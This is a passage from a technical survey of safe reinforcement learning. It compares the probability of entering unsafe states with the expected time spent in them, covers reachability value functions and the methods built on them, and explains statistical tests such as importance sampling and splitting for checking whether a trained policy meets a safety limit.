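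The researchers measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the entry probability, although training had limited the time spent in unsafe states. On the walking task, their method had far fewer unsafe episodes than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. On the squatting task, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same reward, and it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. For the drone, raising the penalties made plain PPO unstable. The trained policies ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided two obstacles flying at it.

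### When a violation ends the episode

When rewards are negative and the simulator stops at the first violation, the agent can increase its return by entering U. Suppose the robot receives −1 at every step until it delivers its load, and a delivery takes 60 steps. A delivery then has a return of −60, while driving into the pedestrian zone at step 5 ends the episode with a return of −5. With a penalty of λ per entry, the robot drives into the zone whenever λ is below 55. Under a limit of δ = 0.05, the best policy deliberately enters the zone in 5% of episodes, even though the limit was meant to allow for accidents.

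In the navigation task of Chen and colleagues, the reward at every step is minus the squared distance to the goal. If episodes ended on collision, an agent that starts far away could gain by hitting the nearest obstacle, because it would stop accumulating negative rewards. The lunar lander's episodes do end if it crashes, but a crash also adds −100 to the reward.

Such a penalty works if it is at least as large as the greatest total loss possible in the rest of the episode. For the delivery robot in a 100-step episode, the penalty for stopping at step 5 should be about 95. Adding 1 to every reward instead makes each step before the delivery worth 0, so the robot gains nothing by delivering sooner. Letting the episode continue with a violation flag avoids the problem.

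A related problem can arise with shields. Goodall and Belardinelli give every action that the shield rejects a value of 0 when they train the task policy. Their convergence theorem assumes that rewards are never negative, because if all permitted actions have negative values, a rejected action has the highest value and the task policy keeps proposing it. Their media-streaming environment has negative returns, so the theorem covers it only if the program first shifts the rewards so that none are negative.

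### Infinite horizons and finite samples

For an infinite horizon, no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy for the entry probability from a number of samples fixed in advance, unless it knows more about the environment. That number may depend only on the size of the MDP, the chosen error and the desired confidence, and the policy must come within that error of the best one with high probability. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a result of this kind for a broad class of temporal-logic goals in 2021, and Alur and colleagues independently proved one for safety requirements.

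A very small MDP is enough for the proof. The robot chooses between two charging bays and stays in the one it picked. In one environment, bay 1 is safe, but in bay 2 the robot rolls into the pedestrian zone with a tiny probability p > 0 at each step. In a second environment, the bays are swapped. Over an infinite horizon, the entry probability is 0 in the safe bay and 1 in the other for any p > 0, so the wrong choice gives the largest possible error.

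Suppose an algorithm may take up to a million samples. If p is 1 in 100 million, it has at least a 99% chance of seeing no roll, in which case it cannot tell the two environments apart. However it chooses between the bays, it is wrong with probability at least 49.5% in one of the environments. Allowing more samples does not help, because the bound on their number cannot depend on p, and any bound is too low if p is small enough.

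The infinite horizon causes the difficulty, not the choice to count entries instead of time. If every roll lasted one step and ended the episode, the expected time in U would also be 0 in one bay and 1 in the other. Over 100 steps, the unsafe bay has an entry probability of one in a million, so confusing it with the safe one does no harm. A discount factor has a similar effect because it gives almost no weight to the distant future.

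Other assumptions also make the problem learnable. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, they can conclude with 99% confidence that a bay is safe after about 4,600 steps there without a roll. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, they can identify the unsafe bay without any samples. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that every action whose long-run risk reaches the threshold εₜ already reaches it within H steps. With εₜ = 0.0005 and H = 10, this rules out any bay with p below about 1 in 20,000. The training data cannot show whether a real warehouse contains such a bay.

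## Reachability values built from a safety margin

The entry probability depends only on whether episodes enter U, so a robot that misses a pedestrian by five centimetres counts as safe, just like one that keeps two metres away. Control engineers capture this difference by giving each state a safety margin m(s), a number that is negative in U and zero or positive everywhere else. For the warehouse robot, m could be the distance to the edge of the pedestrian zone, with a minus sign inside the zone. If there are several hazards, m(s) is the smallest of their margins.

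The score of an episode is its lowest margin, the minimum of m(s₀), m(s₁), m(s₂) and so on. It is negative exactly when the episode enters U, and it then measures how deep the agent went. It doesn't depend on how long the agent stayed, so an episode whose deepest point is a metre inside U scores −1 whether the agent spends one step there or fifty.

The Hamilton–Jacobi safety value is the best score that any policy can achieve from a given state:

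V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of m(sₜ), with s₀ = s

Suppose for now that each action has only one possible outcome. V(s) is then zero or positive exactly when some policy can keep the agent out of U forever. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of such states the safe set, while *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls it the largest feasible set.

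The name comes from continuous time, where V solves a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. An engineer scores trajectories so that a positive number means success, computes the score under the best control and the worst disturbance, and checks its sign. Many papers reverse the signs, so that negative means safe and min and max are swapped. In the formulas below, positive means safe.

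Solving the equation on a grid takes too much computation beyond about five continuous state variables. This is the main reason for computing V by reinforcement learning instead.

### A car braking before a wall

A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Let the safety margin m be its distance from a wall. At 30 metres, the best policy is to brake at once, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall, so V = 5. At 20 metres, the car is still well outside U, with a margin of 20, but it will hit the wall under any policy. If the calculation lets the car continue past the wall's surface, V = −5.

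At constant speed, V turns negative 1.25 seconds before the impact. Where this happens depends on the car's speed as well as the wall's position. At 10 metres per second, the same car has a V of 13.75 at 20 metres from the wall.

The entry probability can identify doomed states too, because under the safest policy it is 1 wherever V is negative and 0 elsewhere. But the margin also measures how much room is left, which gives a learning algorithm something to improve before any car has hit the wall.

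### The safety recursion

The value obeys a Bellman equation in which a minimum replaces the sum:

V(s) = min{ m(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The max picks the action that leads to the best next state. The min then takes the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come, because staying safe later cannot make up for a violation now.

For example, suppose a car is skidding on ice. It moves two metres per step whatever the driver does, and comes to rest one metre beyond the wall's surface. Starting from V = m, each round of the recursion passes the bad news back by one position:

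| Round | 5 m before the wall | 3 m before | 1 m before | 1 m beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the driver could steer from the first position onto a verge and stay there with a margin of 2, the value at the first position would be min{5, max{−1, 2}} = 2.

The result depends on where the iteration starts. If V starts at −10 in every position, every update returns −10. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the update not being a contraction. The infinite-horizon entry probability had the same problem.

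Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019, which Yu and colleagues and many others have used since:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · m(s) + γ · min{ m(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

This update is a contraction, so it converges to a single solution from any start. If 1 − γ is again read as the probability that the episode stops at each step, the discounted value is an average of the lowest margin so far over episodes of random length. For the skidding car it comes to:

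| γ | 5 m before the wall | 3 m before | 1 m before | 1 m beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | −0.42 | −0.80 | −1 |

At γ = 0.9, the car five metres from the wall has a positive value, although it is certain to crash. Discounting can make the value too high but never too low, because it averages in shorter episodes, and the lowest margin so far can only fall as an episode continues. The set of states with V ≥ 0 therefore contains every safe state, but may also contain some from which failure is certain. Raising γ towards 1 shrinks this error but slows learning.

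### Adding a target

For reach-avoid, the designer adds a target margin g(s), which is positive inside G and negative outside. The agent may choose the moment τ at which it claims to have arrived. The score of the trajectory is then the smaller of g at that moment and the lowest safety margin up to it:

max over τ of min{ g(s_τ), m(s₀), m(s₁), …, m(s_τ) }

Hsu and colleagues derive the matching recursion, which in the present signs is

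V(s) = min{ m(s), max{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

The innermost max picks the best action. The max with g(s) lets the agent stop at s if s scores better than anything it can still reach, and continue otherwise. The outer min applies the safety margin at s, so reaching the target later cannot cancel a violation there.

Computing the states from which the agent can reach G and those from which it can avoid U, then keeping the overlap, would give the wrong set. The overlap includes some states from which the agent can do either but not both. It also leaves out some states from which the agent can reach G before it is eventually forced into U.

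The discounted version again mixes in the case in which the episode stops now:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ m(s), g(s) } + γ · min{ m(s), max{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

Stopping early has the opposite effect here, because an agent that has not arrived when the episode stops has failed. Suppose a robot moving towards a dock passes through four positions with target margins of −5, −3, −1 and 1, and a safety margin of 2 throughout. At γ = 0.9, the values of these positions are −0.12, 0.42, 0.80 and 1, which are the skidding car's values with the signs reversed. The first position has a negative value even though the robot is certain to arrive from there.

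Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set lies inside the true one, grows with γ, and approaches the true set as γ approaches 1 under mild conditions. Discounting is therefore conservative for reach-avoid problems, but for avoidance alone it can classify unsafe states as safe.

The proof assumes exact values, but neural networks only approximate them, so a policy can fail from states where the network predicted success. In theory, the rate of these false successes should be zero. In one test, a simulated car with a limited turning rate had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The false-success rate was 6.6% for a car that could turn quickly and 7.9% for one that turned more slowly. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a game in which one car chases another.

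As a remedy, Hsu and colleagues propose using the network only to choose actions. Before the agent takes an action, a simulator runs the learned policy forward from the state the action would lead to, and the agent proceeds only if that run succeeds. With an accurate simulator, the false-success rate is zero by construction, even if the policy is poor.

They also compared the reach-avoid objective with an ordinary discounted sum of costs, where the cost was −1 at the target and a fixed penalty in U. On a simple map, the sum worked well only with a suitable penalty, and the agent often passed close to obstacles. On a map with two thin obstacles, the sum failed in the region behind them, while the reach-avoid policy was right almost everywhere. However, the discount factor was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for reach-avoid, and a signal from a distant target fades much faster at 0.95. The difference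 in results is therefore not entirely due to using a sum instead of a worst case.

### Discounting without moving the boundary

Akametalu and colleagues had discounted the margin's shortfall from its upper limit, so late violations drifted towards that limit and could change sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid this by multiplying the margin itself by a discount, following a value function from Choi and colleagues. They work in continuous time and mainly with targets, but the same idea for avoidance in discrete steps gives

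V(s) = min{ m(s), γ · maxₐ V(s′) }

A margin of −1 t steps later now counts as −γᵗ, which is closer to zero but still negative. At γ = 0.9, the skidding car's values are −0.73, −0.81, −0.90 and −1, so every doomed position has the correct sign. The update is still a contraction, and El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their version has a single solution, which exactly matches the Hamilton–Jacobi value.

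Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, do the same for reach-avoid against the worst disturbance. In discrete steps, their value corresponds to

V(s) = min{ m(s), max{ g(s), γ · maxₐ V(s′) } }

They prove that the states with V > 0 are exactly the reach-avoid set for any discount rate. For the robot approaching the dock, the values become 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1. The clamped recursion of Pan and colleagues has the same form, except that it averages over next states and reverses the signs.

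The inequality must be strict. An agent that stays safe but never reaches the target has a discounted score that tends to 0, so a value of 0 does not prove success. For the same reason, Li and colleagues require m and g to be strictly above 0 for a state to count as safe or as part of the target.

In practice the exact boundary may be hard to learn. Over an infinite horizon, every state from which the agent can stay safe forever has an avoidance value of exactly 0, because its discounted margins shrink toward zero. A state that leads to a violation one metre deep after 500 steps has a value of −0.0066 at γ = 0.99, so a neural network would have to be accurate to within seven millimetres to distinguish it from a safe state. The older recursion puts the boundary in the wrong place but gives clearly safe states values well above zero. Li and colleagues checked their method on a car model with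 only three state variables, which is small enough for a grid solver.

### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

Maximising V alone produces the safest policy, which ignores the task. Yu and colleagues instead maximise the return and use the safety value as a constraint. They evaluate the current policy π by the same recursion without the choice of action, V_π(s) = min{ m(s), V_π(s′) }, and solve

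maximise E[return] subject to V_π(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s in the largest feasible set

If the agent starts outside that set, a violation is inevitable, so it ignores reward and tries to minimize the worst violation.

A single limit on E[N] needs one Lagrange multiplier, but here each starting state has its own constraint and so needs its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network represents. These multipliers also make it possible to train before the feasible set is known. If some policy is safe from s, λ(s) rises only until the agent finds one; otherwise it rises to a preset cap, where it outweighs the reward. The critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. Under that condition and several others, including a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

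The constraint can also express a budget of unsafe steps. If m is the remaining budget, V_π ≥ 0 means that the agent never exceeds the total, as Sauté RL requires.

In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended above and below its permitted altitude range of 0.5 to 1.5. The reachability method learned to follow the circle as closely as possible without leaving this range. A Lagrangian method with a limit on cumulative cost earned a higher return but left the range. A third method used control barrier functions, which are hand-designed formulas that restrict how fast an agent may approach a boundary. It also stayed within the range, but mostly flew horizontally. On three Safety Gym tasks, the reachability method had the fewest violations of the methods tested, including PPO-Lagrangian, with a comparable or better return.

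Yu and colleagues report more violations early in training, because the agent explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Their theory also requires deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy.

### Iterative reachability estimation

The worst margin can be a poor training signal once an agent has entered an unsafe state. Suppose a robot has already been two metres inside the pedestrian zone. Its score would then be the same whether it left at once or spent fifty more steps one metre inside. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object to reachability-constrained learning for this reason, and because it does not guarantee that the agent will return to the feasible set when it could.

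Their method, RESPO, uses the entry probability to decide what the agent should optimise and a cumulative cost to measure safety. One network learns p(s), an estimate of the probability of ever entering U under the safest policy, through the discounted recursion p(s) = max{ 1[s ∈ U], γ · p(s′) }. The policy then maximises

(1 − p(s)) · (return − λ · cost) − p(s) · cost

averaged over starting states, where return and cost are the expected discounted totals from s. When p is 0, this is the usual Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero. When p is 1, the agent only reduces the cost, which gives it a reason to leave U. In deterministic environments, Ganai and colleagues prove that with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy returns to its feasible set whenever some policy can, and does so at the lowest cumulative cost.

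The learning rate of p should be lower than the policy's, but not too low. If p learns as fast as the policy, it describes the current policy, which may fail in states where a better one would succeed. If p learns too slowly, λ becomes very large in the meantime. In tests, both a higher and a lower rate reduced the return.

RESPO generally had the highest return among the safe methods in six simulated environments, with few or no violations. In a task where a point robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, reachability-constrained learning had a slightly higher return than RESPO but over three times as many violations. On a drone task with 5% random noise, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than RESPO but several times the safety cost. The theory of Yu and colleagues does not cover these environments, because either the environments or their policies were random.

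In one ablation, keeping p but replacing the cumulative cost with the worst margin led to very high costs. In another, PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero earned almost no reward on some tasks. Combining p with the cumulative cost therefore seems to matter more than either part alone.

RESPO has no tolerance δ for the designer to set. In a random environment, even the safest policy may have a 1% risk from almost every state, and the method then puts 99% weight on a zero-cost requirement that no policy can meet. Discounting p also understates risks far in the future.

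### Least-cost reach-avoid

RC-PPO, the method of So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, addresses the minimum-cost version of reach-avoid. It adds two variables to the state, a violation flag y (−1 until the first entry into U, then 1) and a remaining budget z for the cost. Success then means arriving in an enlarged target, where the agent is in G, the flag is still −1 and the budget has not gone below zero. Its margin is

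g′(s, y, z) = min{ g(s), −C · y, z }

for a positive constant C. The avoidance requirement is now part of the target, so the recursion only has to ask whether the agent ever reaches it:

V(s, y, z) = max{ g′(s, y, z), V(s′, y′, z′) }

Training has two phases. In the first, each episode starts with a random budget, and the policy learns to act on whatever budget it receives. The second makes the policy deterministic, retrains the value function for it, and searches for the smallest starting budget at which V is at least 0. If the safe route to the dock that uses the least charge needs 40 units, the search should end at 40. The search can repeatedly halve the interval, so it takes only a few evaluations.

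On an inverted pendulum, a policy with a small budget saved energy but never got the pendulum upright, while one with a large budget got it upright quickly but used a lot of energy. With the budget found by the search, the policy swung the pendulum back and forth to build up momentum. In a simulated wind field, a drone learned to fly downwind at first, so it reached its goal sooner and with less energy.

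With rewards only at the target, RC-PPO had the highest success rate on all six benchmark tasks. When So and colleagues added rewards for getting closer to the target, the baselines' best success rates became comparable to RC-PPO's, but RC-PPO's cumulative costs were still up to 57% lower. To check whether badly chosen weights explained the gap, So and colleagues ran a grid search over the weights of the constrained MDP that the baselines had to solve in place of the real problem. RC-PPO did better than every trade-off the search found. So and colleagues also give a small example in which no choice of weights leads to the optimal policy.

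Once the flag has changed, success is impossible, so RC-PPO no longer distinguishes between leaving U and staying there. A related weakness, which So and colleagues acknowledge, is that two policies that both miss the target can have the same value even if only one of them is unsafe. Their theory assumes deterministic dynamics, although RC-PPO kept its cost advantage when they added noise to the controls.

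### A reachability value as a warning signal

More recent work also uses reachability values in ordinary cost limits. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a car to swerve around sudden obstacles on slippery roads. Braking or steering hard enough to miss the obstacle can make the car spin, so their margin combines the gap between the two vehicles' outlines with a measure of the car's stability. They learned the discounted safety value from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres, converted it into a continuous cost, and limited the expected total of that cost with a PID-controlled multiplier.

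In simulation and in real-vehicle tests, the car reached its goal more often with this method than with the baselines and kept larger safety margins. The limit again applies to an average, but each step's cost now depends on where the car is heading as well as where it is.

### Averages of the worst margin

Hamilton–Jacobi methods usually handle uncertainty by assuming the worst disturbance within known limits. This works when the disturbance is bounded, such as a gust of at most ten metres per second. If a wheel can slip by any amount, however improbably, the worst slip may drive the system into U from every state, in which case V no longer separates good states from bad.

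An algorithm that learns from samples will more naturally average over outcomes. The sign of that average does not have the same meaning. Suppose two policies produce the following lowest margins:

| Policy | Lowest margin of an episode | Average | Entry probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | +0.2 in 60% of episodes, −0.1 in 40% | +0.08 | 0.40 |
| E | +0.1 in 99% of episodes, −20 in 1% | −0.101 | 0.01 |

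Requiring the average to be at least 0 accepts D, which enters U in two episodes out of five, and rejects E, which enters U in one out of a hundred. This could be the right choice if harm grew in proportion to depth, but the average is not a reliable measure of how often the agent enters U.

The recursion introduces a further error if it averages before taking the minimum. Suppose the present margin is 0.05, and the lowest margin from the next state onward is −0.1 with probability 0.4 and +0.2 otherwise. The average lowest margin over the whole episode is 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.05 = −0.01. The recursion min{ m(s), E[V(s′)] } instead gives min{0.05, 0.08} = 0.05, which has the opposite sign.

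A designer can reshape the margin to bound the entry probability. If m is at most 1 outside U and at most −19 inside, then for a policy with entry probability p, the lowest margin in each episode averages at most (1 − p) − 19p = 1 − 20p. If that average is at least 0, p ≤ 0.05. The bound applies to the average over whole episodes, not to the output of the recursion above, and it is loose whenever safe episodes pass close to U. The jump from a small positive margin to −19 also brings back some of the noise that the gradual margin was supposed to remove.

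### Computing the probability itself

Hoshino and Nakahira learn the stochastic reach-avoid probability directly, as an ordinary sum of rewards on an enlarged state. In continuous time, the probability under the best policy also satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the recursion for w. They use this equation as a second training signal.

The critic is trained to minimise three errors: the usual mismatch between its predictions and sampled transitions, the amount by which it violates the differential equation at randomly chosen states and times, and its error on the boundary, where the probability is known to be 1 on G and 0 on U. Because the probability jumps suddenly at the boundary, the method smooths the edge of the target slightly. Training starts with the error on sampled transitions and gradually adds the other two. Checking the equation requires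 a model of the dynamics and the noise, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not need.

The first test uses a point on a line. The agent chooses a speed between −1 and 1, random motion is added, and the point must reach 2 within two units of time. There is no unsafe set, and the exact success probability is known. Starting from 0, always moving right at full speed succeeds with a probability of about 0.63. In a worst-case analysis, every starting position below 2 would count as a failure, because the random motion has no limit.

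| Training signal | Runs with a good policy | Accuracy of the learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled transitions only (TD3) | 10 of 10 | lower |
| Differential equation and boundary only | 4 of 10 | high in the 4 good runs |
| Sampled transitions first, then the equation | 10 of 10 | about as high as in those 4 |

The six failed runs violated the differential equation no more than the successful ones did. They had converged to nearly constant solutions that satisfied the equation at most of the tested points but did not describe the probability. Only a comparison with sampled trajectories revealed the failures, so a small equation error is not evidence that the value is correct.

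The harder test was a car that has to enter a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. Seven state variables and the remaining time put it beyond ordinary grid solvers. Hoshino and Nakahira trained on sampled transitions for 5 million updates and then added the equation over another 10 million, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex adjusted the weights of the errors between rounds. They compared the learned probabilities with the success rates of simulated runs:

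| Training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Sampled transitions, fixed time limit | 0.0657 |
| Sampled transitions, random time limit | 0.0636 |
| With the equation, after 10 million updates | 0.0617 |
| With the equation, after 15 million updates | 0.0586 |

The gain over the fixed-limit baseline is about 11% and comes mostly from states far from those the car usually visits. Near the usual states, training on sampled transitions alone was more accurate. An error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.24 in the probability. This is accurate enough to identify promising starting positions, but much too coarse to check whether a policy meets a reach-avoid threshold of 0.95.

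## Testing whether a trained policy meets either limit

An engineer can run a trained policy for n test episodes and record N for each. If the policy stays fixed and every episode starts afresh, the recorded values are independent draws from the distribution of N, and the engineer can test both limits on the same data.

### Counting episodes with a violation

For the entry probability p, each episode is a yes-or-no trial. A policy completes n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean episodes, the engineer can therefore reject, with 95% confidence, every p that had less than a 5% chance of producing this result. The largest p that remains is

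1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Tight tolerances need far more episodes:

| Tolerance δ | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

A test that requires a perfect record also rejects many good policies. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose acceptance tests for policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. They calculate how many episodes a tester needs for a tolerance of 0.05 at 90% confidence if some episodes fail. The last column below applies their figures to policy B, whose true entry probability is 0.02:

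| Violations allowed | Episodes | Chance that B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40% |
| 2 | 105 | 65% |
| 5 | 184 | 83% |
| 10 | 306 | 95% |

Each of the four tests has at most a 10% chance of passing a policy with an entry probability of 0.05, so the extra episodes mainly reduce the chance of failing a policy that should pass.

The tester has to fix the pass rule in advance and allow for repeated attempts. If an engineer trains 20 policies, each with an entry probability of exactly 0.05, and gives each a 59-episode test, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Testing the selected policy again on new episodes corrects for this. GS and colleagues instead divide the permitted error among nine tests when they test one policy under nine noise settings.

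### Averages and rare long stays

The expected time is harder to test because a few long stays can make up most of it. Policy B has a 36% chance of showing no violation in 50 episodes. Its N has a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires 4,900 episodes.

The usual confidence interval, the mean plus or minus about two standard errors, can fail badly here. In 13% of 100-episode tests, B has no violations. The measured mean and standard deviation are then both 0, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.

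Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it uses only the largest possible value of N. With 95% confidence,

E[N] ≤ measured average + (T + 1) · √(ln 20 / (2n))

For 100 episodes of 100 steps, the added margin is 12.2 steps, about ten times the margin that B's standard error would give. Reducing it to one step takes about 15,000 episodes. GS and colleagues apply this kind of bound to a simulated car. After 10,000 episodes, the measured average cost was 28.88 and the upper bound was 43.88. The margin of 15 is the same for every policy, so proving that the car meets a limit of 25 would require a measured average of at most 10.

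Bounds that also use the measured variance can be much tighter. For B, the empirical Bernstein bound has a typical margin of about 0.28 steps after 10,000 episodes, compared with 1.22 for Hoeffding's.

If no test episode enters an unsafe state, the entry probability gives a tighter bound on the expected time than Hoeffding's inequality does. After 299 such episodes of 100 steps each, the entry probability is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, so E[N] is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. Reaching the same conclusion with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 15,000 such episodes.

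### Making rare violations common

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that violations happen more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a wheel slips in one episode out of 1,000, and half of these slips carry the robot into the pedestrian zone, so the entry probability is 0.0005. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, the tester would see about five entries, and the estimate would have a relative standard error of 45%.

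If the simulator makes the wheel slip in half of all episodes, the same number of runs contains about 2,500 entries. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an entry, because slips are 500 times as common as in reality. The estimate is still 0.0005 on average, but its relative error falls to 1.7%. When random disturbances occur at many steps, an episode's weight is the product of the real-to-simulated probability ratios over all steps. Multiplying each weight by N instead of by the violation flag estimates the expected time, but a simulator tuned to produce entries may still produce few long stays.

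Choosing which disturbances to make more common is the difficult part. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a neural network to choose them according to the system's current state. On four simulated systems, mostly with rule-based controllers, the true failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 episodes, their estimates were off by 6% to 18% on average, compared with 28% to 81% for ordinary sampling. An older method that ignored the state found only one of the two directions in which a pendulum could fall and reported about half the true probability. Its results varied so little between runs that they looked reliable.

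In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to cross uneven ground without falling, colliding hard or getting stuck, so its failure rate is 1 minus a reach-avoid probability. A second network learned which terrain was most likely to cause failures, and the test used that terrain more often. From about 120,000 weighted episodes per version, they estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original controller and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved one. The weighted test produced at least 681 failures of the original controller, compared with the roughly 43 that ordinary sampling would have produced.

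One weakness is that the same network guided the controller's training, decided when to switch to a specialist controller, and selected the test terrain. If it wrongly rates some terrain as harmless, the robot trains less on that terrain and the test rarely includes it. The test can still draw any terrain, so the estimate stays correct on average, but most runs of the test may miss this failure.

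He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that places a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the trials were only as informative as about 12 equally weighted ones. The interval comes from resampling the same 50 trials, so it cannot account for kinds of failure that did not occur in them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims for a high-confidence bound instead of an estimate, and samples from a mixture that keeps every weight below a known maximum.

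Splitting copies episodes that approach the unsafe states, without changing the disturbances. The tester sets a series of levels, such as coming within 4, 2 and 1 metres of the pedestrian zone. Whenever an episode reaches a level, the simulator saves the state and starts several new runs from it. The entry probability, p, is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on up to entering the zone. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that if each of these probabilities is about 0.1, the amount of simulation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p.

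For example, estimating an entry probability of one in a million takes six levels. With 1,000 independent runs per level, the relative error would be about 23%. Ordinary sampling needs about 18 million episodes to achieve the same error. The real error with levels is larger because copies of the same episode resemble one another.

Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, with enough randomness afterwards for the copies to diverge. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels. Levels based on distance alone ignore the robot's speed, which a reachability value would take into account. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a similar problem with older ways of setting levels, which ignore timing even when a rare event depends on unlikely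 timing.

Approximate simulations that need less computation can also help. In *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025), combining simulations at several levels of detail gave smaller errors than both ordinary sampling and splitting on a five-dimensional test system.

### What more episodes cannot reveal

All these calculations assume that the test environment matches the real one. GS and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if the car missed its goal or had a cost above 100. A car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% of episodes under normal conditions. The failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3% when they changed the car's mass and the friction by up to 25%. But adding random noise to its observations, scaled to 5% of their range, raised the failure rate to 74%, which tests without noise would not have revealed, however many episodes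 they included.

Their pass marks also need careful reading. The same car failed the test under normal conditions, with 460 failures in 10,000 episodes, but passed with 444 when noise was added to its actions, and chance could easily explain a difference that small.

Real trials may also depend on one another. *Physical AI* notes that they can share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. Suppose an engineer runs ten clean trials on each of six floors, and the outcome depends only on the floor. Treating these as 60 independent trials gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the entry probability, but there are effectively only six independent trials, which give a bound of 39%. Sampling a new environment at random for each trial avoids this dependence. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) assumes such sampling when it seeks confidence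 intervals for a robot's average real-world performance. These intervals apply only to environments drawn from the same distribution.

A badly drawn unsafe set U causes errors that no statistical method can detect. If the map places the edge of the pedestrian zone half a metre too far from the robot's route, the robot can drive among pedestrians in every episode without registering a violation. Saving full trajectories, not just violation flags, at least lets the engineer correct U later and recount the violations.

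Sampling can miss violations that occur between samples, which also weakens the bounds. Sampling once per second catches only 30% of 0.3-second crossings, so 299 clean episodes bound the true entry probability at 0.033 instead of 0.01. A simulator can reduce this error with little extra computation, because it usually computes the physics more often than the policy acts. For example, the humanoid simulation of Mestres and colleagues computes 200 physics steps and 50 policy decisions per second, so a tester could check for violations at every physics step.

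### What papers report

According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, the main benchmarks measure a trained policy's safety by its average cost per episode. The 2026 comparison of CSPO with 11 other algorithms uses the same measure. Mestres and colleagues instead plot the fraction of episodes with at least one violation.

The probability of entering an unsafe state and the expected time spent in unsafe states don't determine each other. CSPO's average cost of 23.7 on the goal task, where episodes last 1,000 steps, is compatible with any entry probability from 0.024 to 1. If 5% of the humanoid's 500-step episodes contain a violation, the expected time in unsafe states could be anything from 0.05 to 25 steps.

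The average and the share of bad episodes can even move in opposite directions. GS and colleagues tested a point robot with and without uniform noise in its observations, again for 10,000 episodes each:

| Observations | Average cost | Episodes with cost above 100 | Episodes that missed the goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 29.28 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 21.7 |
| Noise at 5% of the range | 26.13 | 8.2% | 18.2% | 3.6 |

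With noise, the share of episodes with a very high cost almost quadrupled, but the average cost alone would suggest that the robot had become slightly safer.

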